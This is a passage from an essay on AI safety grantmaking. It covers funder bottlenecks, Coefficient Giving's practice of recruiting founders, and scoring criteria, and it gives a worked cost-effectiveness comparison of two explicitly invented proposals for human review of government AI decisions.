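Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people do this job. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to distribute. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, but the shortage of grantmakers is plausible and not new. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI governance, it said it might have to pause the call for lack of staff. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, described the same bottleneck, though he also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

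Coefficient now puts more effort into creating such projects. Staff look for a gap, recruit a founder and help to set up the organisation. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that starting organisations takes far more work per dollar at first but can prove worthwhile later. For example, Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100.

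This approach suits structural risk, because few organisations work on it and funders can't tell from theory whom to pay. Berger writes in the letter that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan. But he warns of the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. The California Endowment made a similar mistake when it wrote its first plan without the residents.

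Relying on one big funder causes other problems. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that Coefficient was slow to expand technical safety grants and asks others to correct its blind spots. Coefficient claims it can usually find outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It advises donors, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right that a group lobbying for oversight of government is more credible if its money doesn't all come from one billionaire couple. Lightcone Commons, a new platform, offers another way to spread decisions, by letting donors rely on evaluators with good track records and split the cost of grants.

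### Should funders score proposals?

Applicants can't easily see how AI safety funders decide what to fund. One critic, who had helped run homelessness grant competitions in about 30 American counties, complains that the five largest institutional funders don't score most AI governance proposals against written criteria. In the homelessness competitions, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had pledged. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. The critic argues that without such criteria, staff may fund whatever appeals to them, and that AI governance work produces results too slowly and unclearly to correct their choices.

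Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for technical researchers, lists 21 research areas, with stars on the favourites and daggers on those that face a high bar. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funding call worth about $10 million, explains what the funders want and what they won't support. Applicants can learn from these documents which subjects are welcome, but not how staff would weigh a likely small success against an unlikely big one.

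The critic's proposal is reasonable, especially since it would let staff overrule the score if they explained why in writing. But human influence is harder to count than flats, so whether the proposal works depends on the criteria. The six conditions of systems change would be very poor criteria.

### A choice between two invented proposals

Suppose a funder receives two proposals. All the details and numbers are invented.

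The oversight proposal comes from a small team that wants one large American state to regulate how its agencies use AI. Agencies would have to keep records of their AI systems' decisions, and anyone could request a review by an official with the power to overturn a decision. The team needs $2 million.

The narrative proposal is a national campaign against the idea that AI will inevitably replace people in public life. Its organisers hope public pressure will win the same right to a human review across most of the country. They need $10 million, which is realistic for this kind of work. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement is spending that much on coverage of AI.

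Staff begin by labelling both proposals with the six conditions.

| Condition | Oversight | Narrative campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | A right to a human review | New laws that follow public pressure |
| Practices | Agencies keep records of AI decisions | Newsrooms report on who loses influence |
| Resource flows | Money for officials who review cases | Money for journalists and organisers |
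| Relationships and connections | Agencies meet auditors and unions | Churches, unions and newsrooms work together |
| Power dynamics | People can challenge a decision | Voters gain influence over lobbyists |
| Mental models | Officials stop treating AI output as final | The public stops seeing replacement as inevitable |

Each proposal gets six out of six, so the labels don't help the funder choose. If staff rank the proposals by depth, the campaign comes first on both FSG's triangle and Meadows's list because it aims mainly at mental models, but neither ranking includes cost or the chance of success.

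To compare the two, the funder uses a common unit, a year in which one person can get a human review. If a fifth of the remaining protection erodes each year, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or five full years.

| Estimate | Oversight | Narrative campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the grant | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of success without it | 10% | 4% |
| People protected if it succeeds | 10 million | 200 million |
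| Protection lost each year | 20% | 10% |
| Worth in full years | 5 | 10 |
| Cost | $2 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain from the grant, in person-years | 10 million | 40 million |
| **Expected gain per $1 million** | **5 million** | **4 million** |

Oversight comes out slightly ahead. If the funder had ignored what would happen without each grant, it would have credited the campaign with 12 million person-years per $1 million and oversight with 7.5 million, and chosen the campaign. The campaign's grant adds only two percentage points because others are already doing similar work. For example, the Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and plans campaigns to move people "from concern to action".

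A slightly different estimate would reverse the result. If the grant raised the campaign's chance of success by three percentage points instead of two, the campaign would come out ahead with 6 million. Before deciding, the funder could spend perhaps $300,000 testing the campaign's messages in two states. The test would show whether the messages change opinions, but not whether that would lead to changes in the law. The unit is also crude because it omits a successful campaign's possible effects on jobs and elections.

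### What a loop diagram could change

A loop diagram would be most useful for estimating how long the protection lasts. Drawing one for the oversight proposal might reveal this loop:

*fewer officials to review cases → slower reviews → fewer people asking for one → less apparent need for reviewers → fewer officials to review cases*

If the loop is strong, the state might lose half of its protection each year instead of a fifth. The protection would then be worth two full years, the gain would fall to 2 million person-years per $1 million, and the campaign would be the better choice. The diagram shows a possible repair: the team could write a minimum number of reviewers into its bill, whatever the demand. If this raised the cost by $250,000 and brought the yearly loss back to a fifth, the gain would be about 4.4 million and oversight would again be the better choice.

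Unlike the labels, the diagram would have changed the grant. But staff would need evidence for the figure of one half, such as how quickly agencies have cut reviewers in older appeal schemes. The diagram also can't show what the proposal should cost or whether someone else would pass the same law.

For the campaign, a diagram might include the advertising that AI companies would buy in response. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture is the critical system because a shift in culture changes what people want, so they may never feel that they have lost anything. This is a reason to start a campaign early, but also to doubt that it will work, since it depends on people noticing the loss and voting accordingly.

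### Lessons from the earlier cases

The six conditions fitted the California Endowment's programme even though the programme predated them. To avoid crediting a framework with a choice that staff would have made anyway, an AI funder can have them write down which proposal they would choose, and on what terms, before anyone applies the framework. If either changes afterwards, the funder can see what difference the framework made. If neither does, the exercise may not be worth repeating, because it delays grants. A grantmaker who directs $17 million to $33 million a year and spends three weeks on a systems map holds up about $1 million to $2 million of grants.

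Delays caused much of the harm in Los Angeles. Applicants should therefore explain how the grant is meant to work, as Longview's call requires, and say how long each step will take. The oversight team might expect a law to pass after two years. If the state plans to hand most of its decisions to AI within one year, the law would come too late, and the funder might do better to support a quick change to the state's purchasing rules.

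Democracy Fund stopped funding its work on Congress even though it was proud of that work. A funder is more likely to stop for good reasons if it says at the start what would end a grant. For example, it could say that the oversight team's grant will end if no legislator has introduced the bill within 18 months.

Funders that practise hits-based giving, as Longview does, also need a rule for judging the whole portfolio. *Our grantmaking process*, one fund's account of its methods, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that may get no attention or may influence national governments. Suppose each such grant has a 10% chance of a big success, independently of the others. The chance that every grant fails is then 12% for twenty grants and 1.5% for forty. A funder should not be alarmed if all twenty fail, but should abandon the 10% estimate if all forty do.

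The evaluators of the Shifting Systems Initiative couldn't measure changes in grants, but an AI funder can record how many proposals it newly accepted or rejected, how much money moved and which terms changed. By this standard, Coefficient Giving's grantmaking changed in 2025. Staff saw that better AI had made safety experiments more useful, and that the field was now short of money and talent more than ideas. They published a detailed call for proposals, simplified approval, and raised technical safety grants from $46 million to $157 million. As far as Coefficient Giving's letter shows, no systems-change framework was involved. The size of the grants doesn't show whether AI is safer as a result.

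### Where the comparison with social programmes fails

The California Endowment's programme lasted ten years, and AI funders may not have that long. Berger writes that people who expected very capable AI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did. In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it becomes too late for either proposal to matter. If oversight takes effect after two years and the campaign after five, the gain per $1 million falls to about 4.1 million person-years for oversight and 2.4 million for the campaign. Short deadlines favour grants that take effect quickly, but a funder that made only those grants would neglect the basic research that Kulveit and colleagues consider necessary. That is a good reason to spread the money, as Coefficient does.

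Funders also have few precedents to learn from. Researchers can't run a trial on a world economy the way they could compare more than a thousand Zambian schools. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes how, in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. That case shows that foundations can act early on a new danger, but governments owned those weapons, while private companies build the most advanced AI.

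These companies also change much faster than a school district or a housing department. A law about one kind of AI agent could be out of date before it takes effect, so the oversight team should define a person's right to a review without referring to the technology. The companies compete with funders for staff too. According to Coefficient's letter, some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company.

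Finally, the California Endowment could rewrite its framework six times because none of its mistakes stopped it from trying again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lose enough influence may also lose the means of getting it back. This is a reason to pay somewhat more for grants that keep correction possible, such as those that preserve records, appeals and officials' power to refuse. But a grant can also help make a bad rule permanent. If officials approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them, a law requiring their signature protects nobody and lets the agency claim that a human is in charge. The oversight team could guard against this by writing an expiry date into its bill, so that legislators have to check whether the reviews ever overturn any decisions.
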